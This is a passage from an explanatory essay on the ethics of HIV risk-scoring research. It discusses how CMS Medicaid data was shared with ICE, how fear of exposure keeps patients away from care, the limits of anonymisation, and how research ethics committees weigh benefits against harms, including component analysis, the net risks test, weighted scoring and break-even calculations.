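The largest recent case of health data being repurposed involved patients' personal information held by the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, and it did not begin with a leak. For years CMS had a policy of using this information only to run its health programmes. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had a matching policy, dating from 2013 or earlier, of not using it to enforce immigration law. The government publicised both policies, and patients enrolled on that understanding.

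In June 2025 CMS began sharing Medicaid data with ICE. In July the two agencies signed an agreement giving ICE access to databases covering more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. A group of states sued, and in August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily stopped ICE from using those states' data (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). Judge Vince Chhabria found that the agencies had apparently not considered how the change would affect Medicaid, but he saw nothing categorically unlawful about sharing the data.

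The agencies then wrote down their reasons. ICE considered how much people in the country unlawfully had relied on the old promise, and decided that this reliance deserved "little to no weight". In a second order, on 29 December, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this reasoning for basic details such as addresses, because federal statutes clearly entitle the immigration authorities to them. It also noted that the rules under HIPAA, the medical privacy law, permit disclosure for law enforcement. The judge blocked everything else, including medical records, because the agencies hadn't explained what they wanted or why.

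The December order protects only the 22 states that had sued by then. The court set no limits on the Medicaid information ICE can obtain for the other 28, the Bangor Daily News (2026) reported. On 3 September 2026, the judge added that ICE may not have the data of immigrants with valid visas, according to *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* (Becker's). He was unsure about people with temporary permission to stay, such as those who arrived as children and are protected by the DACA programme, and told the two sides to work out an agreement.

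| Medicaid data | 22 states that sued | Other 28 states |
|---|---|---|
| Address, phone number, birth date, immigration status and Medicaid ID of people in the country unlawfully | ICE may have it | No limit from this court |
| Data on citizens, permanent residents and holders of valid visas | ICE may not have it | No limit from this court |
| Data on people with DACA or similar temporary protection | Left to negotiation in September 2026 | No limit from this court |
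| Medical records | ICE may not have them | No limit from this court |

These limits are temporary, and the government has already broken them. In January 2026, CMS sent ICE a file on millions of people, including people in the country legally, according to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026). ICE passed the file to Palantir, a data analytics firm whose app shows agents the addresses of people they may be able to deport. At a hearing in April, the government agreed to stop using the 22 states' data until the judge clarified his order, according to *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight* (Adlin, 2026). In July, the government admitted that CMS had accidentally sent ICE the same file again. An ICE official said the agency had deleted the second copy and not used it for law enforcement.

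None of this involved a research project, but a team building an HIV score should take two lessons from it. The first is that a ban on sharing medical records doesn't protect a patient whose address is enough to find him, and clinics need addresses to send appointment letters. The second is that researchers' promises about future use protect patients only as far as the law supports them. Deportation could kill a patient with HIV if he were sent somewhere without reliable treatment, though the court's orders and the news reports don't identify anyone this has happened to.

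Courts have recently allowed similar transfers of other kinds of data. In November 2026 a judge ordered New York City to give the federal government subpoenaed information about people living in a Bronx homeless shelter, according to Scripps News' *Judge orders Mamdani to comply with ICE records request in NYC* (2026). In a separate case, a federal judge in New York refused to block HHS's plan to share aid recipients' information with the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, because the nonprofits challenging the plan had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*.

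### Staying away from the doctor

Fear of exposure can harm people even if nobody misuses their data. A pregnant woman who thinks the clinic will pass on her address may skip her check-ups, and a man who thinks the same may wait too long to get a chest infection treated. Others may keep their appointments but say less. The Working Group worries that patients will stop telling doctors about domestic violence or thoughts of suicide if they learn that software searches their notes.

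The Medicaid lawsuit produced some evidence of this. Senior Medicaid officials from California, Washington, Maryland and Delaware, along with representatives of health care providers, described widespread fear among immigrants, people leaving Medicaid, and less use of emergency and preventive care. The judge concluded from the states' evidence that the policy threatened to disrupt Medicaid significantly. Still, these witnesses were supporting one side of the lawsuit, and their reports of fear and lost patients don't show how many people became ill or died.

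Researchers have measured a related effect more firmly. A brief in the case by the National Health Law Program (NHeLP, 2025) cites a 2020 analysis of census data by Randy Capps and colleagues, which found that immigrant families' use of public benefits fell steeply around the time of the "public charge" rule. That rule allowed officials to count the use of some benefits against people applying for permanent residence. But giving up a benefit is different from giving up medical care. Those families also feared that using the benefit would count against them, rather than that they would be found through a database.

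A direct test could compare medical visits by immigrant families before and after June 2025, in states with and without the court's protection. The results would be hard to interpret because immigration raids also increased people's fear of leaving home, and many patients may not know which states the order covers. The plaintiff states complained in March 2026 that they couldn't give residents basic information about how the federal government was using their health data.

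An HIV score could lose all its benefit if even a small share of patients avoid the clinic because of it. In the earlier invented example, the score prevented six infections that ordinary care would not have prevented. Suppose the same clinics already have other patients on PrEP, and that the medicine prevents 40 infections among them over the same two years. If 15% of those patients hear about the scores, stop coming and don't get PrEP elsewhere, and their risk is average for the group, six of those 40 infections will happen after all. The project will then have prevented no infections overall, but it will still look successful in its own records, because the patients who left are no longer in them.

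### Why so few of these harms are on record

The table separates what people have documented from what could plausibly follow.

| Danger | Documented | Plausible, but not shown in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Sicker Black patients missed extra care; a sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases; higher mortality linked to inaccurate oximeters | Deaths caused by one model's low scores |
| Exposure | Police sought data on sex workers; some outing campaigns ended in suicide | Arrest, violence or suicide after a risk score leaked |
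| Enforcement | Medicaid data on millions of people improperly reached ICE and Palantir | Death after deportation of someone ICE found through health data |
| Avoidance | Officials reported people leaving Medicaid; census data showed immigrant families using fewer benefits | Deaths from illnesses that people left untreated |

The right-hand column partly reflects how hospitals and governments keep records. A death certificate lists the infection that killed a man, but not the letter that made his family throw him out or the appointment he was afraid to attend. Police record an arrest but may not record which database led them to the address. Victims also have good reasons to keep quiet, because a gay man who complains that a clinic outed him has to tell more people that he is gay.

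Errors are easier to find, but only with data on many patients. Doctors see alerts for one patient at a time, so hospitals could use the sepsis model routinely without noticing how badly it performed. Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs and scores of the algorithm they studied, along with data on the patients' later health, and they note that outsiders can rarely study a commercial algorithm this way.

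Tiffin and colleagues infer from the scarcity of reported confidentiality breaches in poorer countries that oversight and detection there are lacking. They are probably right, but reports would also be scarce if breaches were rare. A committee shouldn't treat the absence of reports as proof of safety, nor should it assume a number of deaths without evidence. The lack of evidence also has practical effects. The nonprofits in New York lost because they couldn't show irreparable harm, and harm of this kind is very hard to show in advance.

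### Would anonymisation and secure storage be enough?

A hospital might reply that the remaining risk is small because it removes names, encrypts its files and lets only a few people open them. These measures do protect against many ordinary dangers. Encryption usually keeps a thief from reading the files on a stolen laptop, and access controls stop a receptionist from looking up her neighbour. In the Working Group's phone scenario, the company would give the government only totals for each area, so officials would never see one person's movements. A table of ages and test results is also much harder to match to individuals than a record of everywhere they have been.

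Data security does not prevent an algorithm's errors, however. The care-management algorithm would have passed over the same sick patients even if their data had been perfectly secure. Removing sensitive details can even hide bias, since Obermeyer and colleagues found it only because the hospital had recorded patients' race.

Tiffin and colleagues also point out that anonymisation gets weaker as data become more detailed. The Working Group goes further, saying that true anonymisation no longer exists. That is too sweeping for a simple table of totals, but fair for phone records or long medical histories. Anonymisation would not have helped in Malawi, because the danger came from the map of crowds.

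The Medicaid case is the hardest one for the hospital's reply, because security measures don't stop the agency that holds the data from choosing to hand it over. The agency did so here, and a court found that much of the sharing was lawful. ICE also couldn't easily undo the transfer. After the agency deleted the misdirected file in July 2026, a wider search found that half a dozen users still had copies of the January version. An official conceded that it was technically difficult to promise that ICE had found every copy. When the states asked how the government had made sure that Palantir no longer had the data, officials answered that they had shared the file in a Microsoft Teams chat and had deleted it from the chat.

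Secure storage makes patients less likely to avoid care only if they believe their records are secure. Tiffin and colleagues report that people in poorer countries may doubt that electronic records are confidential, and Medicaid patients now have a concrete reason to doubt it too. A hospital with excellent security could still lose patients because of what another agency did.

Under the Working Group's rule, nobody should collect data they cannot protect. It recommends keeping data on separate private servers or with a neutral intermediary, and planning for a change of government before collecting anything. For the HIV project, that could mean calculating a score during a visit and not storing it, keeping addresses out of the research file, and destroying the key that links records to names as soon as the files are matched. The team would then have no list for police or immigration officers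 to demand. But it also couldn't check whether the people it flagged in March had caught HIV by October, or whether the model was missing women again.

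## How are benefits and harms weighed, step by step?

A research ethics committee may have to decide whether the safety gained by not storing HIV scores is worth losing the chance to check them. The Belmont Report calls for a systematic assessment without explaining how to make this decision. In *A framework for risk-benefit evaluations in biomedical research*, Rid and Wendler (2011) complain that nearly all guidelines require an acceptable balance of risks and benefits but give little concrete help in judging it. Committees therefore judge it unsystematically and may leave some participants exposed to excessive risks.

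Ethicists have proposed three main remedies. Component analysis and the net risks test both break a study into parts and apply rules to each part. Ethicists designed both for clinical trials, and they fit software less well. Weighted scoring, which comes from decision analysis, turns the judgement into numbers.

### Component analysis

Charles Weijer and Paul Miller's component analysis is the most influential method, according to the handbook chapter *Risk-Benefit Analysis* (2021). The committee lists everything the researchers will do to participants and classifies each procedure as therapeutic or non-therapeutic. A procedure is therapeutic if there is good reason to believe that it may benefit the participant directly, as a new drug might. It is non-therapeutic if researchers do it only to answer their research question, as with an extra blood test.

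*Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2011) sets separate rules for therapeutic and non-therapeutic procedures. A therapeutic procedure must satisfy clinical equipoise, which means that expert practitioners honestly disagree about which treatment is better. For a non-therapeutic procedure, researchers must minimise the risks as far as good science allows, and the remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to the knowledge expected. If the participants are vulnerable, such as children or adults who can't make their own decisions, the risks of non-therapeutic procedures may be no more than a minor increase above minimal risk. The committee can approve the study only if every procedure passes.

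Suppose a trial alerts doctors at half its clinics to patients' HIV scores and also collects a year of phone location data from every patient. The alerts are plausibly therapeutic, and they satisfy equipoise because experts can honestly disagree about whether they work better than usual care. Collecting the location data is non-therapeutic. The benefits of the alerts can't offset the risks of collecting this data, so the team must justify those risks by the knowledge the data adds. This is the method's main strength, since it stops a team from attaching risky data collection to a helpful service.

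When a team trains a model on old records, nobody receives an intervention, so the whole project is non-therapeutic. The committee only has to decide whether the team has minimised the risks and whether the remaining risks are reasonable. If the records are from children, the cap on risk also applies.

Critics object that the line between therapeutic and non-therapeutic procedures is blurry, since almost anything researchers do has some slight chance of helping a participant. They add that the distinction can lead to arbitrary decisions. For example, two studies might keep people with depression off medication for the same few weeks, at the same risk. The committee may weigh that risk against the knowledge to be gained if the purpose is to scan the patients' brains. But a study that compares a new drug with no treatment must satisfy equipoise and may fail, although its untreated patients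 are in the same danger. Defenders can reply that a slight chance of benefit doesn't make a procedure therapeutic, because the method requires a reasonable belief that it may help. This makes the line clearer, but it doesn't explain why the two groups of patients should get different protection.

Other critics reject equipoise itself, arguing that it wrongly gives researchers a doctor's duty to do what is medically best for each person. In a BMJ debate, Hey, London and colleagues defend equipoise by answering that patients have an interest in competent care whether they are in a trial or at their doctor's clinic. Their answer is convincing for a trial of HIV alerts, where the patients are at their doctor's clinic, but it has little bearing on a data scientist who trains a model and treats nobody. Much of the dispute over component analysis therefore concerns the trial stage, which many algorithm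 projects never reach.

### The net risks test

David Wendler and Franklin Miller devised the net risks test as an alternative that doesn't require sorting procedures into two kinds. Once the researchers have reduced the risks of each procedure, the committee compares it with the participant's alternatives, including not having it. A procedure that is at least as good for the participant as every alternative has no net risk. If a procedure is worse than at least one alternative, the shortfall is its net risk, and the committee must decide whether that risk is low enough and whether the procedure's social value justifies it. The committee then adds up the net risks of all the procedures, because several small risks may add up to a large one.

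*Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* (Wendler, 2006) illustrates this with an imaginary malaria trial. All the children get standard treatment, and half also get an experimental drug. Researchers take a few extra blood samples for research, beyond those the doctors need. The committee can set aside the standard treatment and the doctors' samples, because the children would have had those anyway. It compares the experimental drug plus standard treatment with standard treatment alone, and may find no net risk. The research samples don't benefit the children, so all of their risk is net risk.

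Because children can't consent, their net risks must be very low. Many guidelines set the limit at the risks of daily life, and some regulations allow a little more. Wendler insists that "daily life" should mean the life of an average healthy child, since otherwise researchers could expose children in a war zone to enormous risks because those children already face them. By the same reasoning, researchers running an HIV study can't justify exposing a gay teenager to further danger because his neighbours already threaten him every week.

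Rid and Wendler later expanded the test into seven steps. *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* (Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues, 2012) summarises them. The right-hand column applies the steps to an invented trial in which doctors receive HIV alerts and patients fill in a questionnaire about their sex lives.

| Step | What the committee does | In the HIV trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ensures that the study has enough social value, and increases it | Checks that the trial is large enough to detect a change in PrEP use |
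| 2 | Identifies the research procedures | Separates the alerts and the questionnaire from care the clinic already gives |
| 3 | Evaluates and reduces the risks to participants | Hides the alerts from receptionists |
| 4 | Evaluates and increases the possible benefits to participants | Gives doctors a quick way to refer patients for PrEP |
| 5 | Decides whether any procedure has net risks | Finds that the questionnaire does, because it offers patients nothing |
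| 6 | Decides whether the benefits of other procedures justify those net risks | Considers whether the alerts make up for the questionnaire |
| 7 | Decides whether social value justifies the net risks that remain | Judges what the answers will add to knowledge |

Component analysis forbids the offsetting in step six. Wendler's teaching slides, *Risk-Benefit Assessment in Clinical Research*, report that many commentators also reject it, calling it the "fallacy of the package deal". Offsetting seems fair if a patient can have the alert and refuse the questionnaire, but not if the researchers make her fill in the questionnaire in return for the alert.

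To decide whether a procedure's benefits to a participant justify its risks, a committee can consider whether a well-informed clinician would recommend it. Wendler calls this the informed clinician test in a set of slides. Such a clinician might well recommend a conversation about PrEP, but would be unlikely to recommend that a patient let researchers link her records to train a model, so the linking has net risk. Wendler acknowledges that there is no algorithm for this judgement, and the test doesn't establish how much net risk is too much.

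*Refuting the Net Risks Test* (2007), a reply published alongside Wendler and Miller's proposal, lists five things a good method must do: protect participants, let research proceed, explain how doctors can offer trials to their own patients, deal with studies that mix different kinds of procedure, and define standards that committees can apply consistently. It concludes that the net risks test does none of them. That conclusion is too sweeping, because the test can deal with mixed studies by examining one procedure at a time.

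The charge about consistent standards is more serious, since two committees can easily disagree about what counts as "excessive". Supporters of the test can use the risks of daily life as a standard for people who can't consent, but they have no equally definite standard for adults who can. Component analysis has the same weakness because, as *Risk-Benefit Analysis* points out, it leaves reviewers to decide which non-therapeutic risks are "reasonable". The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which publishes international research guidelines, takes a middle way by keeping equipoise and adding a final judgement on the study's total risks, but that judgement is equally open to interpretation.

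### Weighted scoring

Bernabe and colleagues think both methods wrongly combine four tasks. The first, which they call risk-benefit analysis, is to find out what could happen and how likely it is. The others are to judge how much each outcome matters, change the study to make it safer or more useful, and decide whether it may go ahead. A committee that tries to do all this in a few hours will fall back on intuition. Bernabe and colleagues would give the first task to the study's sponsor, which has the experts. The committee would judge for itself how much each outcome matters, review the proposed safety measures, and make the final decision.

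This division of labour makes sense for a drug company with a safety department, but it would also let the sponsor control the facts the committee relies on. One of the paper's four authors works for GlaxoSmithKline and owns shares in it. An HIV data team may have no expert on what happens to people after a leak, so the committee would need to look elsewhere for that expertise.

For the evaluation they suggest tools from decision analysis, among them multiattribute utility theory. The committee lists the outcomes that matter, gives each one a weight for its importance, and scores every option on each outcome. The total is

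total = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + (weight 3 × score 3) + …

Bernabe and colleagues illustrate this with made-up scores for two psychiatric drugs, where higher is better. They allow for more criteria, but the six they give are enough to calculate a total.

| Criterion | Weight | Study drug | Standard drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave adverse effects | 1.0 | 50 | 70 |
| Triggering other psychological problems | 1.0 | 40 | 80 |
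| Suicidal thoughts | 0.9 | 90 | 40 |
| Safety for younger patients | 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| Dosage | 0.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Administration | 0.4 | 100 | 50 |
| Weighted total | | 276 | 296 |

The standard drug scores 20 points higher than the study drug. If a committee member gives other psychological problems a weight of only 0.4, the study drug scores higher, by 252 to 248.

Rid and Wendler object that an algorithm of this kind gives "one and only one verdict" on each study. Bernabe and colleagues reply, quoting a committee of the European drug regulator, that the scores are valuable because they expose disagreement. If two members reach different totals, they can find the exact weight on which they differ and argue about it. This is a good answer as long as the committee goes on to discuss the total, but a busy committee might well accept it without discussion.

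A bigger problem is that a good score on one criterion can offset a bad score on any other. In the example, the study drug scores 20 points lower than the standard drug on grave adverse effects but 20 points higher on ease of administration. Few patients would accept that exchange. Weighted scoring also has no special rule for vulnerable participants. A committee could give their safety a heavy weight, but a large enough benefit to other people would still outweigh it.

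### Do committees reach the same verdict?

England's Health Research Authority sometimes sends one application to many of its committees and compares the minutes. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed two of these exercises and a third that a research team ran as "mystery shoppers" while seeking approval for a real trial.

| Study | Committees | Outcome |
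|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for repeated urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable |
| Sleep boxes for babies who share a bed with a parent | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable |
| Feeding premature babies around blood transfusions | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable |

A provisional opinion means that the researchers must answer questions or make changes first. The committees also raised different concerns. On average, only 23% to 35% of the points a committee raised were also raised by more than half of the others. In the sleep-box study, some committees saw including vulnerable young mothers as a problem, while others saw it as necessary.

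These figures probably overstate how much the committees would have disagreed in real life. In the herbal-medicine and sleep-box exercises, the committees knew the review was an exercise and couldn't talk to the researchers, who might have settled many of their doubts. In the mystery-shopper exercise, they could talk to the researchers, and most eventually agreed to the study. The three that still refused objected to enrolling babies by default unless their parents opted out, a dispute about consent that a better method of weighing risks wouldn't have resolved.

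Evidence from HIV research is more relevant, but there is less of it. *Global Health Perspectives on Race in Research* mentions an American study of adolescents that used a single protocol at 11 clinical sites. The sites' review boards assessed its risks and benefits differently. Reviewers can also disagree about whether a study needs this assessment at all. Weijer and colleagues describe the Keystone study, which taught staff in 103 intensive care units to prevent infections from catheters. The review board at Johns Hopkins University ruled it exempt. After an anonymous complaint, federal officials decided that it had needed full review at every site and the consent of both staff and patients. The researchers stopped collecting data, although infections had fallen from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero.

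Schmit, Ferdinand and colleagues (2024), in *Case study on communicating with research ethics committees about minimizing risk*, surveyed a small panel of people who work for review boards about research on existing records. All 17 agreed that linking identifiable records carries a risk of a confidentiality breach. Only nine listed social or economic harm, and one listed physical harm. Of the 13 people who remained in the final round, 11 thought that the subjects of such research face no more risk than in ordinary digital life. A reviewer who starts from that view will class an HIV project as minimal risk and do very little weighing, whichever method the committee uses.

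Wording also easily sways intuition. *Risk-Benefit Analysis* describes an experiment in which people imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Only 18% chose radiation when told that 68% of surgical patients were alive after a year, but 44% chose it when told that 32% had died. Similarly, an HIV team that calls its database "99% secure" could get a more favorable response than one that reports a 1% chance of a leak.

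### A dating app and a phone network

The Working Group on the Ethical Use of Novel HIV Data and Analytics tested its thinking on several invented projects modelled on real ones. Two of them illustrate the net risks test well because they look alike but get different results. Each starts with research on volunteers and, if the model works, becomes a nationwide programme.

| | Dating app | Phone network |
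|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Users who answer questions about their sex lives and share account data | People at HIV clinics and other venues who report their HIV status, answer a survey and share phone data |
| Other people whose data researchers use | Accounts the volunteers exchange messages with | Phones the volunteers call or text |
| Whom the programme scores | Every account in the country | Every SIM card in the country |
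| What the scores lead to | Messages about HIV prevention to flagged users | A map of areas that need more services |
| Who holds the individual scores | The app company | The phone company |

The app researchers would record how many messages a user sends and to how many accounts, how long each session lasts, and whether it falls in the early hours, because these may be signs of risky meetings. They would not read anybody's messages.

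A committee would begin with social value, where both projects have a weakness. The app's model would learn to predict a risk category based on a questionnaire, not who later catches HIV. The phone model would learn from surveys and self-reported HIV status. A model that predicts questionnaire answers well can still predict infections badly, much as the care-management algorithm predicted cost well but illness badly. The committee could fairly ask the team to check the model against later HIV tests, though that would mean collecting more sensitive data.

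Next, the committee assesses each procedure separately. The app's questionnaire tells volunteers their own risk category, which may prompt them to get tested or ask for PrEP. For someone who wants to know their category, filling in the questionnaire is probably better than not taking part, so it has no net risk. Handing over account data doesn't benefit the volunteers, so all of its risk is net risk. But they have agreed to it, and under step six the committee may decide that the benefit of the questionnaire makes up for that risk.

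The people the volunteers exchange messages with have not consented and get no questionnaire. All of their risk is therefore net risk, which only social value can justify. The team could reduce this risk by recording how many accounts a volunteer contacts but not which ones, or by asking those users for permission. Either change might make the model's predictions less accurate, but the app research could then reasonably pass.

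The phone research is harder to approve. Location records show where a phone is in the evening, which usually reveals where its owner lives, and the researchers would hold these records alongside the owner's HIV status. Under the proposal, volunteers would get no useful information in return. The research would also expose the people volunteers call, whose locations are as revealing as the volunteers' own.

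The net risks test wasn't designed for the programmes, which come after the research. But a committee can't judge the social value of the research without considering them, because the model can prevent infections only if someone uses it. The test counts only the risk that a project adds. Both companies already hold the messages, calls and locations, so the added risk comes from the new label on each account, which makes the existing data far more dangerous to the account holder if anyone else gets hold of it.

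Unlike a flagged app user, who receives a message, a phone's owner receives nothing personally, although a mobile clinic may come to the area. Charities already find such areas by hand, which is slow and produces results that soon go out of date, but doesn't require scoring anybody. The phone programme would also score children, for whom the limit is minimal risk or slightly more, and it is very hard to describe a lasting HIV score tied to a child's movements as a risk that small. The Working Group adds that governments which tracked phones during the Covid-19 pandemic did so in a declared emergency, whereas the HIV epidemic has no end date. The phone company does protect people by keeping individual scores from the government, but on these facts the programme should fail.

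### A break-even calculation

The app's programme is a closer call, and an example with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on. Suppose the app has 100,000 users, of whom 500 will catch HIV within a year. The model flags 5,000 people, including 200 of those 500, so its sensitivity is 40% and its positive predictive value is 4%. Among people who start PrEP because of the flag and would otherwise catch HIV, PrEP protects only 70%, since some will stop taking it.

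| Invented example | 10% of flagged future cases start PrEP | 1.5% start PrEP |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Future cases among them | 200 | 200 |
| Future cases who start PrEP because of the flag | 20 | 3 |
| Infections averted | 14 | 2.1 |
| Break-even point | 0.0028 | 0.00042 |

The lower figure borrows the Kaiser trial's uncertain 1.5-point difference in PrEP care, a looser measure than starting the medicine.

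On the other side of the scale is a leak of the 5,000 flags. Let p be the chance that the list leaks, and q the chance that a person on it then suffers a serious harm, such as violence, arrest or the loss of a home. The expected number of serious harms is 5,000 × p × q. If one serious harm counts the same as one infection, the project breaks even when

5,000 × p × q = infections averted.

So the project does more harm than good when p × q is above 14 ÷ 5,000 = 0.0028 in one case and 2.1 ÷ 5,000 = 0.00042 in the other. The next table gives the largest chance of a leak at which the benefits still match the harms.

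| Chance of serious harm to each exposed person | Largest tolerable chance of a leak, if 10% start PrEP | If 1.5% start PrEP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 28% | 4.2% |
| 1 in 20 | 5.6% | 0.84% |
| 1 in 5 | 1.4% | 0.21% |

The app looks worthwhile in a country where few people exposed by a leak would be seriously harmed, provided the messages work. If one in five would be seriously harmed, and the messages work no better than the Kaiser prompts seem to have, the company would have to keep the chance of a leak to about one in 500 for the app to be worthwhile.

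Nobody knows either probability. The company can estimate how often databases like its own leak, but hardly anyone has counted what happens to people after a leak of HIV data. Two reviewers could reasonably put q at 1 in 100 and 1 in 5 and reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence. The chance of a leak also has to cover the whole time the company keeps the list. If it is 1% a year and the company keeps the flags for ten years, the total is nearly 10%, while the benefit in the table comes from a single year. Deleting the flags after the messages are sent would improve the balance of benefit and harm more than most improvements to the model would.

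The averages also don't show that the harm would be concentrated in a few projects. If 10% start PrEP, q is 1 in 20 and p is 5.6%, the project exactly breaks even on average. About 17 times out of 18, nothing leaks and the project averts 14 infections without causing serious harm. In the remaining case, about 250 people are seriously harmed at once. A team could therefore run several such projects without a leak and wrongly conclude that there was no risk.

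The people harmed would almost all be different from the people helped. At most 14 of the 5,000 avoid an infection that year, and the rest carry the risk of exposure without that benefit. Whether the risk is worthwhile also differs between users. Before anyone knows who will catch HIV, the average flagged user has a 14 in 5,000 (0.0028) chance of being spared an infection. If p × q is lower than that, taking part is worthwhile for the average user as well as for the group. A man whose family would attack him if they found out has a much higher chance of serious harm, and he may also be less likely to risk keeping PrEP at home. Taking part is not worthwhile for him even when it is for the group, and nobody in this programme has asked him whether he wants to take part.

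Counting one serious harm as one infection is a moral choice too. HIV is lifelong, but people can live with it if they get treatment, whereas a serious harm could be a killing. If a serious harm counts as five infections, the break-even point in the better case falls from 0.0028 to 0.00056. Anyone who thinks the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to help has a reason to count a serious harm as more than one infection, even when the two are equally bad for the person who suffers them.

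### What each method does with these numbers

Under component analysis, the committee would first decide whether the message is therapeutic. It may help the flagged users who would otherwise catch HIV, but 4,800 of the 5,000 would have stayed negative that year anyway. If the message counts as therapeutic, it is acceptable only if experts honestly disagree about whether it is better than ordinary outreach, and they may well disagree. Keeping the list after the messages have gone out is a separate, non-therapeutic act, and the 14 averted infections can't justify it. Component analysis therefore leads quickly to the useful demand that the company delete the flags unless it needs them to learn something. If it does need them, the committee must decide whether the risk is reasonable, and the method gives it no way to judge whether 0.0028 is.

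Unlike the break-even sum, the net risks test compares scoring users with the alternative of sending the same message to all 100,000 and scoring nobody. The broadcast would reach all 500 future cases instead of 200, so it would avert the same 14 infections if only 4% of them started PrEP. The Working Group describes broadcast messages as having limited effect and targeted ones as more effective. With this model, a targeted message would have to be more than two and a half times as persuasive as the broadcast to avert more infections. The team could test whether it is by sending both kinds to volunteers before scoring a whole country. If the broadcast did as well, scoring people would add risk and no benefit, and the committee could refuse it without settling p or q.

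If targeting does prove better, the test becomes harder to apply. Wendler's paper on children recommends assessing groups separately when some face much higher risks, and considering whether to exclude them. The app company would have to find out which users have violent families, and a list of those users would be at least as dangerous as the list of flags. Even if the company could exclude them safely, the committee would still have to decide how much social value justifies the net risk to everyone else, and the test provides no rule for deciding that.

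Weighted scoring makes each committee member write down how much weight they give each outcome. Suppose two members both vote against the app. One thinks a leak is likely, and the other thinks that exposing a gay man to his family is five times as bad as an infection. Better security might change the first member's mind but would do much less to change the second's. The committee could also ask app users to weigh the outcomes using the standard gamble, a method that estimates how bad people think an outcome is from the risks they would take to avoid it. Their answers would be a better guide than the committee's own guesses, but would show only what people would risk for themselves, not what a company may risk on their behalf.

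The scores can't fill in the missing probabilities, and a precise total may hide that somebody guessed them. The total also stays the same if the same amount of harm falls on the people with most to lose, unless the committee adds fairness as a criterion and weights it. A member who believes that no number of averted infections could justify a foreseeable killing can't express that belief as a weight, because a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm with a finite weight.

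## Can benefits to others justify a risk of death?

Ethicists disagree about whether preventing enough infections could ever justify a foreseeable killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* describes the question of when we may expose some people to risk for the benefit of others as one of the more fundamental in moral theory.

An invented case makes the answers easier to compare. A hospital network works in a country where gay sex is a crime and armed groups sometimes murder gay men. It wants to link 50,000 patients' records, without asking them, to train a model that finds people who don't know they have HIV. The model has a 10% chance of working. If it works, clinics will use it on a million other patients, and early treatment will prevent 200 deaths over ten years. But the file also holds addresses and notes revealing that 100 of the patients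 are gay men. There is a 1% chance that an armed group will seize the file before the research team destroys it. If that happens, the group will kill ten of the 100 men.

| Invented case | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | 10% × 200 | 20 |
| Expected deaths | 1% × 10 | 0.1 |
| Average risk of death per patient in the file | 0.1 ÷ 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Risk of death for each of the 100 men | 0.1 ÷ 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
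| Each future patient's chance of being saved | 20 ÷ 1,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

Much of the recent debate about risks of death concerns challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to study a disease or test a vaccine. In *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)*, Nord‐Bronzyk, Young and colleagues (2026) put the risk of death in an ordinary car ride at up to 1 in 300,000. The average patient in the file faces a lower risk than that, so a committee that looked only at the average might call the project minimal risk, even though each of the 100 men faces 500 times the average.

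### Adding up the lives

The maximising view adds up expected lives saved and subtracts expected deaths. Steel (2026), in *When Is Social Value Proportionate to Research Risks?*, gives it an exact form by taking the phrase "risk-benefit ratio" literally:

ratio = (probability × size of harm, summed over participants) ÷ (probability × size of benefit, summed over everyone else)

Once researchers have made a study as safe and useful as they can, Steel would count its risks as proportionate if the ratio is 1 or less. Rid and Wendler asked committees to imagine what a fully informed and impartial judge would decide. Steel objects that this gives committees no method for working out what the judge would decide.

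The ratio for the HIV file is 0.1 ÷ 20, or 0.005. The file would still pass if the model's chance of working fell to 1 in 2,000. Steel acknowledges that trials on common diseases tend to pass even when they are very unlikely to succeed, because future patients so outnumber participants. *Exploring the ethics of tuberculosis human challenge models* gives an example. It starts from 1.1 million tuberculosis deaths a year and supposes a 25% chance that a challenge trial brings a vaccine forward by four years. The vaccine cuts deaths by 30% and reaches 80% of people:

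1,100,000 × 0.25 × 4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 264,000 lives saved

Pessimistic guesses put the number of lives saved at 26,400, and optimistic ones at 1.1 million. The ratio of benefit to risk passes the test either way, because a volunteer's estimated risk of death from a weakened strain is only about 2 to 6 in a million. A test this easy to pass gives participants little protection by itself. Steel also assumes informed consent and a separate limit on each participant's risk.

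A pure maximiser would drop those conditions and approve the HIV file even if its seizure were certain, because ten deaths are fewer than 20. The maximiser can reply that a massacre would frighten patients away from clinics, and that the resulting deaths should be counted too. Miller and Joffe, in *Limits to research risks*, also advise caution partly to preserve public trust. But Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, point out that an argument from trust depends on the public finding out. The same risk could then be acceptable in a study that nobody hears about, so loss of trust can't be the whole explanation of what is wrong with getting ten men killed.

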